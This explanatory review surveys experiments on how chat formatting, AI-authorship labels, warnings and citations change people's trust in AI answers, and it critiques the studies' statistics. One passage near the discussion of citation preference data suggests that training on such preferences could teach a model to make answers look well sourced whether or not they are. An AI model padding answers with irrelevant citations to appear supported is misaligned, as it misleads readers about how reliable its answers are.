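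A clear answer may influence what people do more than how they rate it. In *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025), a study of people using web search and chat, one participant stopped looking once a chatbot gave a clear answer, saying, "That actually sounds logical, so with that, it's basically already answered." Other participants said they would check because chatbots sometimes make things up. A credibility questionnaire might not show that someone had stopped looking.

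*Enjoyment* is a poor candidate because people did not consistently enjoy one format more. They enjoyed the static page slightly more in the first experiment, though not significantly, and the ChatGPT-style reply more in the second.

*Mental effort* did not differ significantly in either experiment, and Huschens and colleagues recorded equal reading times across layouts. Both findings count against Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero's suggested explanation for their own results, that an article makes people read more analytically. But self-reported effort is a crude measure, and people can put the same effort into a page while using more of it to look for mistakes.

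*Social presence* was the only one of the four that was clearly higher for the ChatGPT-style reply in both experiments. Even for that reply, it was below the midpoint of the scale, so most people did not have a strong sense of someone being there.

Surveys of actual users fit this explanation but add little proof. *Personality over Precision* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2025) surveyed 173 Americans and compared people who used both ChatGPT and Google daily with people who used only Google daily. The first group rated ChatGPT as more trustworthy (4.30 against 3.47 out of 5) and more human-like (3.97 against 3.03). They also agreed more strongly that they would prefer ChatGPT for being human-like "despite incorrect or misleading information" (3.52 against 2.72). Regular use could produce all of these answers, and the last one shows a willingness to tolerate errors in a pleasant tool rather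 than a failure to notice them.

Friendliness may lend a chatbot credibility, but it can also backfire. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a chatbot called Drew gave participants misinformation, and they later got a correction from Drew itself, a webpage or an expert. One participant who had learned the truth elsewhere said that Drew had seemed credible "probably because he was so pleasant". Another decided that Drew had been friendly to cover up a lie. The researchers varied the correction but not Drew's friendliness, so these remarks are participants' own theories about why they believed Drew.

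A less psychological explanation, which deserves more attention, is that the two formats differ in how easily people can reread them. People can scan a static page at their own speed and return to an earlier sentence, but with a recording of ChatGPT typing, they have to follow the video's pace, at least until the reply is complete. To catch the contradiction in the wolf answer, a reader has to compare two statements, which is easier when both are on the screen from the start. Anderl and colleagues treat rereading as possible with both ChatGPT and Wikipedia but not with Alexa, yet rereading their typing videos is harder than rereading a static page, though easier than going back over Alexa's spoken answers.

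### Why mediation analysis cannot prove the cause

Anderl and colleagues tested their candidates with mediation analysis, a method for estimating how much of an effect runs through some intermediate step. With one candidate, and leaving out constants, it comes down to two equations:

$$M = aX + e_1$$

$$Y = c'X + bM + e_2$$

*X* is the format, 0 for a static page and 1 for a chatbot reply. *M* is the reader's rating of social presence, and *Y* is their rating of credibility. The number *a* is how much the chatbot format raises social presence, and *b* is how much credibility rises with each extra point of social presence among people who saw the same format. The product *ab* is the part of the format's effect on credibility that supposedly runs through social presence, and *c′* is the rest. The terms *e*₁ and *e*₂ are everything else that affects the ratings.

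In a made-up example, the chatbot format raises social presence by 1 point, and each point is associated with a 0.1-point increase in credibility, so *ab* is 0.1. If the chatbot reply scored 0.3 points higher on credibility overall than the page, social presence would account for a third of the effect in this analysis.

In the real data, people who reported more social presence, easier understanding or more enjoyment also gave higher credibility ratings. When Anderl and colleagues compared the two conversational formats together with the static page, greater social presence appeared to raise credibility, but Alexa being harder to follow appeared to lower it by roughly the same amount. The remaining effect, *c′*, was not substantially smaller than the whole effect, so even if the analysis's assumptions hold, it explained little of the conversational formats' advantage.

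The deeper problem is with *b*, the link between social presence and credibility. Because the researchers assigned the formats at random, a difference in social presence between the groups must come from the format or from chance. But they didn't randomly assign how much social presence each person felt. Some people tick high numbers on every question, so they will report more social presence and more credibility than others, and *b* will come out positive even if social presence has no effect on credibility.

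Timing adds to this problem because participants answered the social presence questions only once, at the end, after they had rated every text. Finding the answers convincing might have made someone readier to say that they came from "an intelligent being", in which case credibility would have affected the social presence ratings.

Anderl and colleagues say their analysis can't establish causes, and they suggest experiments that could. Researchers could remind people reading the static page that humans wrote it, or make the voice assistant sound more mechanical, and see whether credibility changes with social presence. They could test fluency by setting the same text in a font that is harder to read.

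### How the null result and the positive results fit together

Anderl and colleagues suggest that Huschens and colleagues found no effect because their ChatGPT condition didn't feel much like a conversation. This is plausible, and an experiment on typing alone supports it. Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *AI talking science*, gave 1,059 adults in Germany the same correct information about nanoparticles in sunscreen. For some, it unfolded gradually as a chat with typing indicators. Others saw it all at once under headings. People rated the unfolding version as more objective and more credible, whether it supposedly came from a chatbot or from a human scientist. (The headings may have contributed, since only the static version had them.)

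But a lack of movement can't be the whole explanation, because Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero also used still images, and format mattered in their experiment. Unlike Huschens and colleagues, they included false texts.

| Experiment | Did the chat unfold on screen? | Did some texts contain errors? | Effect of the chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huschens and colleagues | No | No | None found |
| Greussing and colleagues | Yes | No | Higher credibility |
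| Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero | No | Yes | Higher credibility for false texts only |
| Anderl and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Higher credibility; lower discernment, significant in the second experiment |

The results don't conflict on this reading. Both experiments with still images found that a picture of a chat window doesn't make a correct text more credible. The picture may make readers less likely to doubt a false text, and a reply that appears gradually on the screen may gain some credibility even when everything in it is right. This explanation remains a guess because the four studies differ in topic, language and rating scale. A single experiment could test it by varying movement and errors separately, preferably with an encyclopedia page that includes its references as the comparison.

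None of these participants asked their own questions. Anderl and colleagues expect that real conversations would strengthen the effect because people would feel more social presence. They may be right, but people in a real conversation can also challenge an answer, and a chatbot can supply evidence against a false belief. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) reports an experiment in three countries in which using a chatbot designed to help people judge claims improved discernment by 0.097 standard deviations compared with a control group. Static text and links brought no significant improvement. The chatbot's gain is tiny, and its lead over the static text, which scored 0.042 above the control group, was only about 0.055. Still, the result suggests that conversation doesn't inherently harm discernment, and that its effect depends a good deal on whether the chatbot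 is correcting errors or making them.

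## What AI labels and warnings change

The format experiments changed how a text looked. Others kept the look the same and added a line saying that AI wrote the text or that it might contain mistakes.

Researchers have had two opposite expectations about how an AI label affects trust. One is based on *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to trust a machine's output less than a person's, especially after seeing machines make mistakes or when a task calls for judgement. The other is based on the *machine heuristic*, a mental shortcut by which people assume that a machine follows fixed rules and has no feelings or interests, and is therefore more objective than a person. UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* describes much the same split among the public.

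Studies of automated news conducted before ChatGPT gave some support to both. According to *Understanding and Perception of Automated Text Generation among the Public*, readers found AI-written news more credible and objective than human-written news in some studies, less credible in others and equally credible in several more. A meta-analysis found that any differences were small. Most of these studies used topics full of numbers, such as weather, earthquakes and company finances, where there is little to interpret and the machine heuristic should be strongest.

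### A chatbot against a scientist

In their experiment on nanoparticles in sunscreen, Greussing and colleagues expected the machine heuristic to make participants trust information more when it was attributed to a chatbot than to a scientist. They told some of the 1,059 participants that the information came from a chatbot called ChatAI and others that the same information came from a scientist, "Prof. Dr. J. Schmidt". They also varied whether the chat unfolded on screen.

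Participants rated the scientist as more trustworthy than the chatbot (5.64 against 5.11 out of 7) and found the information more credible when it came from the scientist (5.38 against 4.96). They also rated the scientist as more objective, which is the reverse of what the machine heuristic predicts. People who gave high ratings for objectivity also gave high ratings for trust, but this has the same weakness as the earlier analysis of social presence, since some people give high ratings to everything.

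The text ended by recommending the sunscreen, and Greussing and colleagues suggest that people may think a scientist better qualified to give that kind of advice. The chatbot was also compared with a professor, whose level of trust is hard to match. Most Wikipedia editors are unknown volunteers, so an encyclopedia article would not necessarily outscore a chatbot by the same half point. Both of the chatbot's scores were about a point above the middle of the scale, so people still trusted it to some extent.

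### News with an AI label

Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested labels on true and false news in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*. In their first experiment, in late summer 2023, 1,976 Americans saw 16 headlines, half of them true. Each story had one headline written by a human and one by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), and each participant saw one of the two. AI labels appeared on no headlines in one group, on all of ChatGPT's in a second, on half of ChatGPT's in a third, and on a mix of ChatGPT's and human-written ones in a fourth. A fifth group saw the label "false" on the false headlines. Half the participants rated each headline's accuracy on a six-point scale, and the other half said how likely they would be to share it.

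Without labels, participants rated ChatGPT's headlines 0.23 points more accurate than human-written ones. The AI label lowered the ratings of ChatGPT's headlines by 0.21 points, nearly cancelling the advantage from their better wording. Ratings fell by a similar amount when human-written headlines wrongly carried the AI label.

The second experiment, with about 3,000 people in the US and UK in March 2024, tested whether the label's effect depended on what people took "AI-generated" to mean. Some participants were told it meant that AI had polished a journalist's article, others that AI had written a first draft from a journalist's sources, and others that AI had chosen the topic and written everything. The label lowered ratings only among people given the last definition or none. People apparently assume that AI did the whole job unless told otherwise.

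*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) found a penalty of similar size in a better sample of 3,861 British adults, drawn from a panel recruited by random sampling of addresses. In mid-2024, participants read a mock BBC News article about universal basic income. Half saw a version that ended with "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence". The line lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale. It also slightly reduced interest in the policy, but had no measurable effect on support for it or on worry about misinformation in general.

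The label's penalty was 0.16 points smaller among the half of participants who had first read a short, neutral explanation of generative AI. This implies a penalty of roughly 0.24 points without the explanation and 0.08 with it. Wang and colleagues suspect that unfamiliarity caused part of the penalty. At the time, only 58% of the British public had heard of ChatGPT and 7% used it weekly. If unfamiliarity did contribute, the penalty has probably shrunk since.

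All of this concerns news, where readers assume that a journalist did the writing, and that assumption seems to matter a lot. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an older experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, who presented the same human-written Airbnb profiles as the work of either a person or an AI. Only people who believed they were seeing a mix of both kinds trusted the "AI" profiles less, a result the researchers called the Replicant Effect.

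People using ChatGPT know that AI wrote every reply, so they would learn nothing new from a label, although people do trust identical search text less when it carries an AI label. The news experiments are probably a better guide to how readers would react to an AI label on an encyclopedia article, where they expect human editors.

### When people admit to using AI

The largest penalties come from research on trust in people rather than in texts. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants for *The transparency dilemma* (2025), and in every one, people and firms that disclosed using AI lost trust. Ober (2025) reports some of the effects in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*: students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed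 AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Participants who knew AI well and used it often reacted the same way, which suggests that familiarity will not remove the penalty altogether.

Schilke and Reimann found that people who disclosed using AI were trusted less even when they said it had only done the proofreading. In Altay and Gilardi's study, a similar explanation removed the penalty for headlines labelled as AI-generated. The results may differ because a headline can be accurate however it was produced, while a person who gives work to AI may seem not to have done their job.

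Schilke and Reimann, in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), found some evidence that disclosing AI use lowers trust. They showed 94 people a letter in which a warehouse director dismissed a worker. Those who learned that ChatGPT had drafted it trusted the director less (2.38 against 2.81, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations) and thought him less committed and less authentic. This is an extreme case, since firing someone seems to be one of the tasks least suited to a chatbot.

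This research applies more to a Wikipedia editor who pastes in a chatbot's text than to ChatGPT's own answers, which readers already know are written by AI. Schilke and Reimann found that trust falls furthest when somebody else exposes the use of AI, so an editor who doesn't disclose it risks losing more trust than one who does.

### When readers have to guess

In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked 69 readers with machine-learning expertise to rate abstracts, the summaries at the top of research papers. People had written some of them. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, had written others from the full papers and edited the human originals to make a third set. About half the readers knew which kind they were rating, and the rest guessed.

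Readers guessed the source of an abstract correctly 35 times out of 98 (36%), close to the 33% expected from picking at random among three options. One reader credited a machine-written abstract to "a well educated researcher".

Readers' trust in an abstract did not vary significantly with who they thought had written it. On a scale from −2 to 2, trust averaged 0.44 for abstracts they thought were LLM-generated, 0.32 for those they thought were human-written and 0.19 for those they thought were edited. This is weak evidence that perceived authorship doesn't affect trust, because readers guessed "LLM-generated" only ten times.

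Akpinar and colleagues also suggest that disclosure itself raises trust, whoever the author is. Their averages don't quite support that:

| Actual author | Trust when readers had to guess | Trust when readers knew |
|---|---|---|
| LLM | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Human | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Human, edited by LLM | 0.28 | 0.83 |

The averages in the last column differ significantly from zero and those in the middle column do not, but this doesn't show that the two columns differ from each other. For abstracts that the LLM wrote alone, the two averages are practically the same. Any gain from disclosure was limited to abstracts with a human author. Learning that a human was involved could have reassured readers, or the gain could be noise in a small sample.

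In *Do People Trust ChatGPT to Write Accurate Statements?*, Buchanan and Hickman (2024) let participants trust a statement, distrust it or fact-check it at a cost. Participants who had to guess the author trusted statements more when they believed a human had written them. Those who were told the author were equally sceptical of humans and ChatGPT, and chose to fact-check more often. Naming any author may therefore prompt people to check, which is more useful than a lower rating.

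Readers can also suspect that AI wrote a text because they already dislike it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) examined 863 critical Amazon reviews of bestselling books and found that 4.4% suggested AI had written the book. Reviewers who suspected AI complained much more about shallow content than other critical reviewers did. Some had concrete evidence, such as an author who didn't seem to exist, but others appeared to use "AI-generated" as a general insult for formulaic writing.

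### Warnings that a chatbot may be wrong

As of January 2026, ChatGPT carried the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Consider checking important information." Greussing and colleagues tested a similar warning on 508 adults in Germany in October 2023. Everyone read a chat in which a chatbot called ChatAI gave correct information about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half also saw a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that quality could suffer.

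The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. Greussing and colleagues report a Cohen's *f* of 0.07 for trustworthiness and 0.06 for credibility. For two equal groups, Cohen's *f* is half the difference between their averages, measured in standard deviations, so ratings fell by a little over a tenth of a standard deviation.

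Greussing and colleagues overstate their result when they write that the disclaimer did not affect these perceptions "at all". They had planned the sample to detect an *f* of 0.15, about twice what they found, so they could easily have missed a small effect. The effects of AI labels are also small, and it took thousands of participants to establish them.

Still, the warning had very little effect. Participants may have ignored it, since 55% failed a question about whether they had seen information on the chatbot's data sources. But excluding those people did not produce a significant effect either. Participants' existing opinions of chatbots were much more closely related to their trust than the warning was (*f* = 0.55). The warning in Hoem and Ervik's Norwegian survey also made no measurable difference.

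Another possible reason is that such warnings are too general. Greussing and colleagues cite research in which specific warnings worked better than generic ones, and suggest testing notices that flag particular information as incorrect. Wikipedia's "citation needed" tag is more specific than ChatGPT's notice because it points to a particular sentence, though it flags missing support rather than an error.

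### Less trust or better discernment

If the sunscreen disclaimer had worked, it would have made people doubt correct information. Greussing and colleagues used no false texts in either experiment, so they could not measure how well people tell true texts from false ones. Wang and colleagues used articles on a single policy and did not vary their accuracy. Akpinar and colleagues did not plant errors in their abstracts, and Schilke and Reimann measured trust in people rather than in texts.

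In Altay and Gilardi's first experiment, participants rated unlabeled true headlines 1.32 points more accurate than unlabeled false ones. The AI label lowered ratings of both by a similar amount, so participants could tell them apart about as well as without it. The "false" label lowered ratings of false headlines by 0.58 points and had no significant effect on true ones, which would widen the gap to about 1.9 points. However, someone has to check a headline before labeling it false, and a mistaken label would make people doubt something true.

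An AI label could improve discernment in one situation, namely if inaccurate texts carried it more often than accurate ones. If it lowers every labelled text's rating by the same amount *δ*, then

$$\text{change in discernment} = \delta \times (p_{\text{inaccurate}} - p_{\text{accurate}})$$

where each *p* is the share of those texts with a label. Suppose that the label costs 0.2 points and appears on 80% of inaccurate texts and 50% of accurate ones. Discernment then rises by 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.06 points, about a tenth of what the "false" label achieved. In Altay and Gilardi's experiment, AI had written half the true headlines and half the false ones, so the two shares were equal and the expected change was zero.

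The notice under a chatbot's replies appears with every answer, right or wrong. Even if everyone read it and took it seriously, it could not by itself help them tell good answers from bad ones. It could help only by getting people to check the answers, as some of Buchanan and Hickman's participants did.

Labelling only some texts may make the unlabelled ones seem more credible. In research on fact-checking, false stories without a warning sometimes gained credibility when others had one, because people took the missing warning as approval. Altay and Gilardi tested for this *implied truth effect* with AI labels in both experiments and found no significant evidence of it.

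Altay and Gilardi describe a study by Toff and Simon in which news articles with an AI label lost much less trust when readers also saw a list of the sources the AI had used. This isn't necessarily an improvement, because if readers never open the sources, the list can reassure them about a wrong article as easily as a right one.

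## What citations do to trust, and whether readers check them

A link under an answer can raise trust in two ways. Readers can open the page and see that it supports the answer, or they can assume that it does without opening it. In the second case, a broken or irrelevant link raises trust as much as a good one. Experiments with AI answers suggest that the second case is much more common, although some of the evidence is weaker than the papers' abstracts make it sound.

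### References on Google's AI answers

*Human Trust in AI Search*, by Haiwen Li and Sinan Aral, examines Google's AI answers to nine queries, collected in January 2024. Some were policy questions, such as whether gun control reduces crime, and others were more practical, such as how often adults need vaccines. Two months later, 4,927 US adults read all nine answers and rated how accurate, believable, complete, trustworthy and biased each one was. The trust score is the average of these ratings, from 1 to 7, with bias scored in reverse. Participants also said how willing they would be to share each answer with a friend.

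Everyone read the same text, but Li and Aral randomly assigned each person to one of six versions of it. The baseline was the plainest version, an AI answer without links. The table shows how much each of the other five changed the ratings, in points on the seven-point scale.

| Version | What participants saw | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional search | The text laid out as an ordinary Google snippet and described as not written by AI | +0.04 | +0.14 |
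| References | The AI answer with clickable links | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| Explanation | The AI answer, after an introduction to the pros and cons of Google's AI search | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| Uncertainty highlighting | The AI answer with doubtful statements in orange and, in some answers, supported ones in green | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Social feedback | The AI answer with the percentage of users who had supposedly found such information helpful | +0.02 | +0.02 |

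These are small effects. References raised trust by less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

The finding that people trust AI search less than traditional search is the weakest of the set. The 0.04-point difference is statistically significant only if each person's nine ratings are treated as independent, which they aren't, since some people rate everything highly. Li and Aral also ran a stricter test, repeatedly shuffling the group assignments to see how often chance alone would produce such a difference, and the p-value rose to 0.27. The effect of references on trust remained significant under this test (p = 0.030), as did people's greater willingness to share traditional search results (p = 0.024). So there is decent evidence that people are slightly less willing to share search text when it is labelled as AI, but not that they trust it less.

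Uncertainty highlighting had the largest effect. According to the abstract, it lowers trust whether the AI's confidence is high or low, but no version showed green highlighting alone. Answers with only orange highlighting scored 0.34 points lower than answers with both colours. If about half the answers were orange-only, that gap would account for nearly all of the average drop in trust. The lower trust may also have been reasonable, because Li and Aral used orange for claims on which they had found conflicting evidence online.

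The table shows little overall effect from social feedback because the effects of positive and negative feedback cancelled out. Trust was 0.21 points lower when participants read that few users (5% to 35%) had found the information helpful than when they read that most had (65% to 95%). The percentages were random, yet changing them affected trust more than twice as much as adding references did.

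### What the invalid references showed

In the reference group, Li and Aral also tampered with some of the links. For five of the queries, they could replace one reference with a broken link, and for two, they could replace one with a working link to an irrelevant page. Answers with a bad link scored 0.02 points lower than intact ones, a difference that was not significant.

According to the abstract, references raise trust even when they are "incorrect or hallucinated". That is a fair description, but the test was mild because only one link per answer was bad, and nobody could tell that a link was broken without clicking on it. The result for broken links is fairly precise, and a drop in trust of more than about 0.05 points is unlikely. For irrelevant links, the margin of error was about 0.13 points either way, which is more than the entire benefit of having references, so the experiment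 reveals little about their effect.

Li and Aral left two queries out of this comparison because Google's original answers already had faulty sourcing. The answer on how governments fight inflation included policies for fighting *deflation* and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". References still significantly raised trust in that answer. They did so on only two other topics, civilian oversight of the police and jobs replaced by AI.

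### One citation, five citations and random ones

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, let 303 people ask their own questions, whereas in Li and Aral's experiment the researchers chose them. In March 2024 each participant typed ten questions into a website, which passed them to ChatGPT running GPT-4 and cut the replies to three sentences. Participants rated their trust in each reply from 1 to 10.

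Some participants saw replies without citations, and others saw replies with one or five citations, shown as bracketed numbers. The web address appeared when they moved the mouse over a number. "Valid" citations were the top Google results for the text of the reply, so even these were not where ChatGPT had got its information. "Random" citations came from other participants' questions.

Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The gap between one and five was not significant, so a single citation did practically all the work. (Replies with citations also took slightly longer to arrive, which may have made them seem better researched.)

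What the study found about random citations is confusing at first. The abstract says that citations increased trust even when they were random. The results section says that random citations made replies significantly less trustworthy. The two statements use different comparisons, as the estimated equation shows:

$$\text{trust} = \text{constant} + 0.394 \times \text{cited} - 0.268 \times \text{random} + \text{demographics}$$

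*Cited* is 1 if the reply had citations, and *random* is 1 if they were random. Compared with no citations, valid ones therefore add 0.39 points, and random ones add 0.394 − 0.268, or about 0.13. The 0.13 is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates, and Ding and colleagues report no direct test of it across all replies, so the evidence for the abstract's claim is weak.

It is also hard to see how random citations could have lowered trust. A random citation looked the same as a valid one until someone moved the mouse over it, and people did so for only about one cited reply in ten. For these replies alone to pull the average down by 0.27 points, participants would have had to rate them about 2.7 points lower. But the replies whose random citations people had checked averaged 7.55, well under a point below the average for cited replies. Participants who had come across a random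 citation also didn't trust later replies less.

Chance is a more likely explanation. Only 87 people got random citations and 110 got valid ones. The analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, so a few harsh raters in one group could look like an effect of the citations. The main result has the same weakness, but it agrees with Li and Aral's much larger experiment.

### Votes for answers with more citations

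People who compare whole answers also seem to like citations, regardless of what the cited sources contain. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 12,000 votes between March and May 2025. Users asked a question, saw replies from two unnamed chatbots with web search, and voted for the reply they preferred.

The analysis uses the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates how likely one competitor is to beat another:

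$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B + \beta d)}}$$

Here *s* is the general strength of each chatbot, *d* is the difference between the two replies in a given feature, measured on a standardised scale, and *β* is the weight of that feature. For the number of citations, *β* was 0.209. If two chatbots are equally strong and one reply is one unit higher on citations, that reply wins about 55% of the time.

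Miroyan and colleagues had an LLM compare each cited page with the claim it was cited for in roughly 800 conversations. Irrelevant citations were associated with nearly as many extra votes (*β* = 0.273) as citations that supported the claim (*β* = 0.285).

The researchers stress that these are correlations. Chatbots that took in more search results cited more pages, and their replies may have been better for other reasons. The votes also measure preference for the whole reply, including its length and style, rather than trust. Still, if many users had been opening the links, replies with irrelevant links should have received fewer votes.

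Replies that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse (*β* = −0.071, or a win rate of about 48% between otherwise evenly matched replies). The researchers' reading of rejected replies suggests two reasons. Wikipedia articles are often too long and broad to answer the specific question, and they are a poor source for something like last night's sports results. Only 19% of the questions in the dataset were simple factual look-ups, which are what people mostly use an encyclopedia for.

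Experts vote differently. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 comparisons in which researchers chose between two LLM answers to scientific questions. An answer with more citations was *less* likely to win, by 3.5 percentage points for each standard deviation. An answer with more varied citations was 1.8 points more likely to win. Variety here means entropy:

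$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where *p* is the share of an answer's citations that go to source *i*. An answer that cites four papers once each scores 2, and one that cites the same paper four times scores 0.

The researchers in this dataset could open the cited papers and probably knew some of them already, which may be why extra citations did not impress them. But Hou and colleagues also controlled for the length and content of the answers, so part of the contrast with *Search Arena* may come from those controls.

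Four LLMs judged the same pairs of answers and preferred varied citations more strongly than the researchers did, by 5 to 7.5 points, even though they could not open the sources. AI companies train their models on both human and LLM preferences, so this preference could teach a model to make its answers look well sourced, whether or not they are.

### Source icons on right and wrong answers

None of these studies shows whether citations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, came closer by showing 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot's reply that was either right or wrong. One wrong reply recommended watering a snake plant every day, and another gave a starting dose five times too high for a blood-pressure drug. Some screenshots had source icons under the reply, some had a confidence rating such as "85%",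 and some had neither.

People could barely tell right replies from wrong ones, rating their accuracy at 3.78 and 3.63 out of 5, respectively. They trusted replies with source icons slightly more than those with confidence percentages, but not clearly more than plain replies. Only about 1,000 participants saw either the plain reply or source icons alone, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as Li and Aral's.

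After Warren and colleagues told people whether the reply was right, trust in right and wrong replies differed by 1.9 standard deviations, and the source icons had no measurable effect. People evidently care a lot about accuracy when they know whether a reply is accurate. The icons gave them no way to find out, because they were part of a still image and couldn't be opened.

### Who checks, and how often

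Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American AI users, and 96% said they verified chatbots' replies at least some of the time, though only 14 people said they always did. The most common methods were looking for more information online and reviewing the sources the chatbot gave.

Observed behaviour is less diligent. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants checked the citations on 193 of 1,976 cited replies, or 9.8%. Even this overstates how often they checked, because a "check" meant moving the mouse over a citation number and seeing a web address, without necessarily opening the page. Some of the movements may also have been accidental. Of those who saw one citation per reply, 25% checked at least once during the experiment, compared with 58% of those who saw five, perhaps partly because five numbers are easier to hit with a mouse.

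Participants gave lower trust ratings to replies they had checked. Ding and colleagues interpret this using the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them. On this view, people checked because they were doubtful. But as with the clicks in Kim and colleagues' experiment, we can't tell from the correlation whether the doubt or the checking came first. The decrease in trust "when participants checked the citations", as the abstract puts it, therefore does not establish that checking lowered trust.

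Li and Aral recorded only the total number of clicks on each page, including clicks on the rating questions. References added about six seconds and a third of a click per answer. Even if every extra click went to a reference, participants opened about one for every three answers. The difference shrank as they worked through the nine queries. People whose first answer contained a bad link trusted it no less than others did (p = 0.75).

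*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) contains the most detailed record of people checking AI answers. The researchers gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a chatbot running GPT-4.1. The chatbot linked to its sources and was wrong half the time. Participants could click a button to search Google for the question or use any other site or chatbot, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

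Most people checked either every answer or none. Eighty-two participants visited at least one non-AI page for every one of the six questions, while 63 never visited one. People who trusted chatbots less were much more likely to look elsewhere. Whether the chatbot's answer was right or wrong had no detectable effect on whether people checked it (p = 0.92).

Those who did check mostly ignored the chatbot's citations, which made up only 1% of the non-AI pages that participants visited. The search button probably drew some people away from the links, but 1% is still surprisingly low for a feature meant to make answers verifiable.

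Visiting more non-AI pages didn't make people more accurate, either. Yazan and colleagues had deliberately chosen questions on which online sources conflict. One question was which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. The researchers' answer was Colombia, and the chatbot's was Venezuela. But Wikipedia's article on megadiverse countries also put Venezuela ahead of Colombia, so a participant who checked there could have become more convinced of the wrong answer.

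People who used other AI tools more than average got more answers right, and Yazan and colleagues suggest consulting such tools as a strategy. But their analysis also found that the same person was no more accurate on questions where they used these tools more than usual (p = 0.98). The advantage may therefore reflect the kind of person who consults several chatbots, and others might not gain anything by copying them.

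These participants knew that software they had agreed to install was recording their browsing. Many others dropped out at the installation step. People asking a chatbot a casual question probably check citations less often than these participants did.

### References on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's readers rarely open its references. Piccardi, Redi and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia*, recorded clicks on references in the English edition for a month and found about one for every 300 page views. The rate was 0.56% on desktop and 0.13% on mobile. Readers clicked references more often in short or lower-quality articles, which suggests that many of them were looking for information the article lacked rather than checking its claims.

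The figures of 0.3% and 9.8% do not show that chatbot users are thirty times more careful. Piccardi and colleagues counted clicks by people in everyday life, while Ding and colleagues counted mouse movements by people paid to judge whether replies could be trusted. A fair comparison would need the same kind of click from people using both sources by choice.

The low click rate also matters less for Wikipedia because many people read the same article, whereas a chatbot's answer usually has only one reader. At one click per 300 views, an article with 30,000 views gets about 100 clicks on its references. Those clicks are spread over all the footnotes, but one reader who finds a bad footnote can fix it for later readers.

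### Whether the cited page supports the answer

Skipping the links would be reasonable if they nearly always supported the answer. In an early audit, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Liu, Zhang and Liang had people check replies from four AI search tools, including Bing Chat and Perplexity. They used two measures:

- **citation recall**, the share of sentences that their citations fully support, which averaged 51.5%
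- **citation precision**, the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to, which averaged 74.5%

Citation precision and recall can differ widely. If a reply has ten sentences and only one has a citation, which fully supports it, precision is 100% and recall is 10%. Readers who open that link will find nothing wrong, and may then trust the other nine sentences even though they have no citations.

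A later audit of medical answers, Wu and colleagues' *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2025), found similar problems in a newer model. Sources did not support about 30% of the individual statements made by GPT-4o with web search, and nearly half of its responses contained at least one such statement. Companies have since replaced all the models in both audits, and current models may well do better. An unsupported statement can also be true, so these figures are not error rates.

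Some mismatches are hard to notice even with the cited page open. The second faulty answer that Li and Aral found, on vaccines, said that a tetanus booster every ten years was recommended for people aged 19 to 26. The linked article was real and relevant, but it recommended the booster for a much wider age range. To catch this, a reader has to find the right line in the article and compare the ages. Someone who only glances at the page will see an article about adult vaccines and feel reassured.

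### When sources help and when they only reassure

Links can do more than reassure: in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, they made people less likely to adopt wrong answers. Whether they have that effect on balance depends on how many people open them. Suppose a share *o* of readers open the source of a wrong answer. Opening it makes them less likely to adopt the answer, by *c* percentage points. Everyone else sees only that there is a link, which makes them more likely to adopt the answer, by *r* points. Then

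$$\text{change in overreliance} = (1 - o)\,r - o\,c$$

With invented values of 2 points for *r* and 30 for *c*, links increase overreliance overall if fewer than about 6% of readers open them. Overreliance rises by about 1 point if 3% open them and falls by 4.4 points if 20% do. Links can therefore look useful in a laboratory, where people have been asked to think about accuracy, but be harmful in ordinary use.

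The value of *c* depends on the cited page. If the page is irrelevant, opening it can show readers that the answer lacks support, but not what the right answer is. If the page repeats the chatbot's error, as Wikipedia's article on megadiverse countries would have done, *c* becomes negative. If the page is long, technical or behind a paywall, many people will give up before they reach the relevant sentence. Wikipedia's readers face this last problem too, because its rules allow editors to cite books and subscription journals.

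Designers can also make checking easier. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight young AI users, who wanted to see the passage an answer relied on next to the claim, instead of just a link. One said she would click on a source but might not bother if she was in a rush. A link can also reassure someone who hasn't read the source. Another participant said that a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research".

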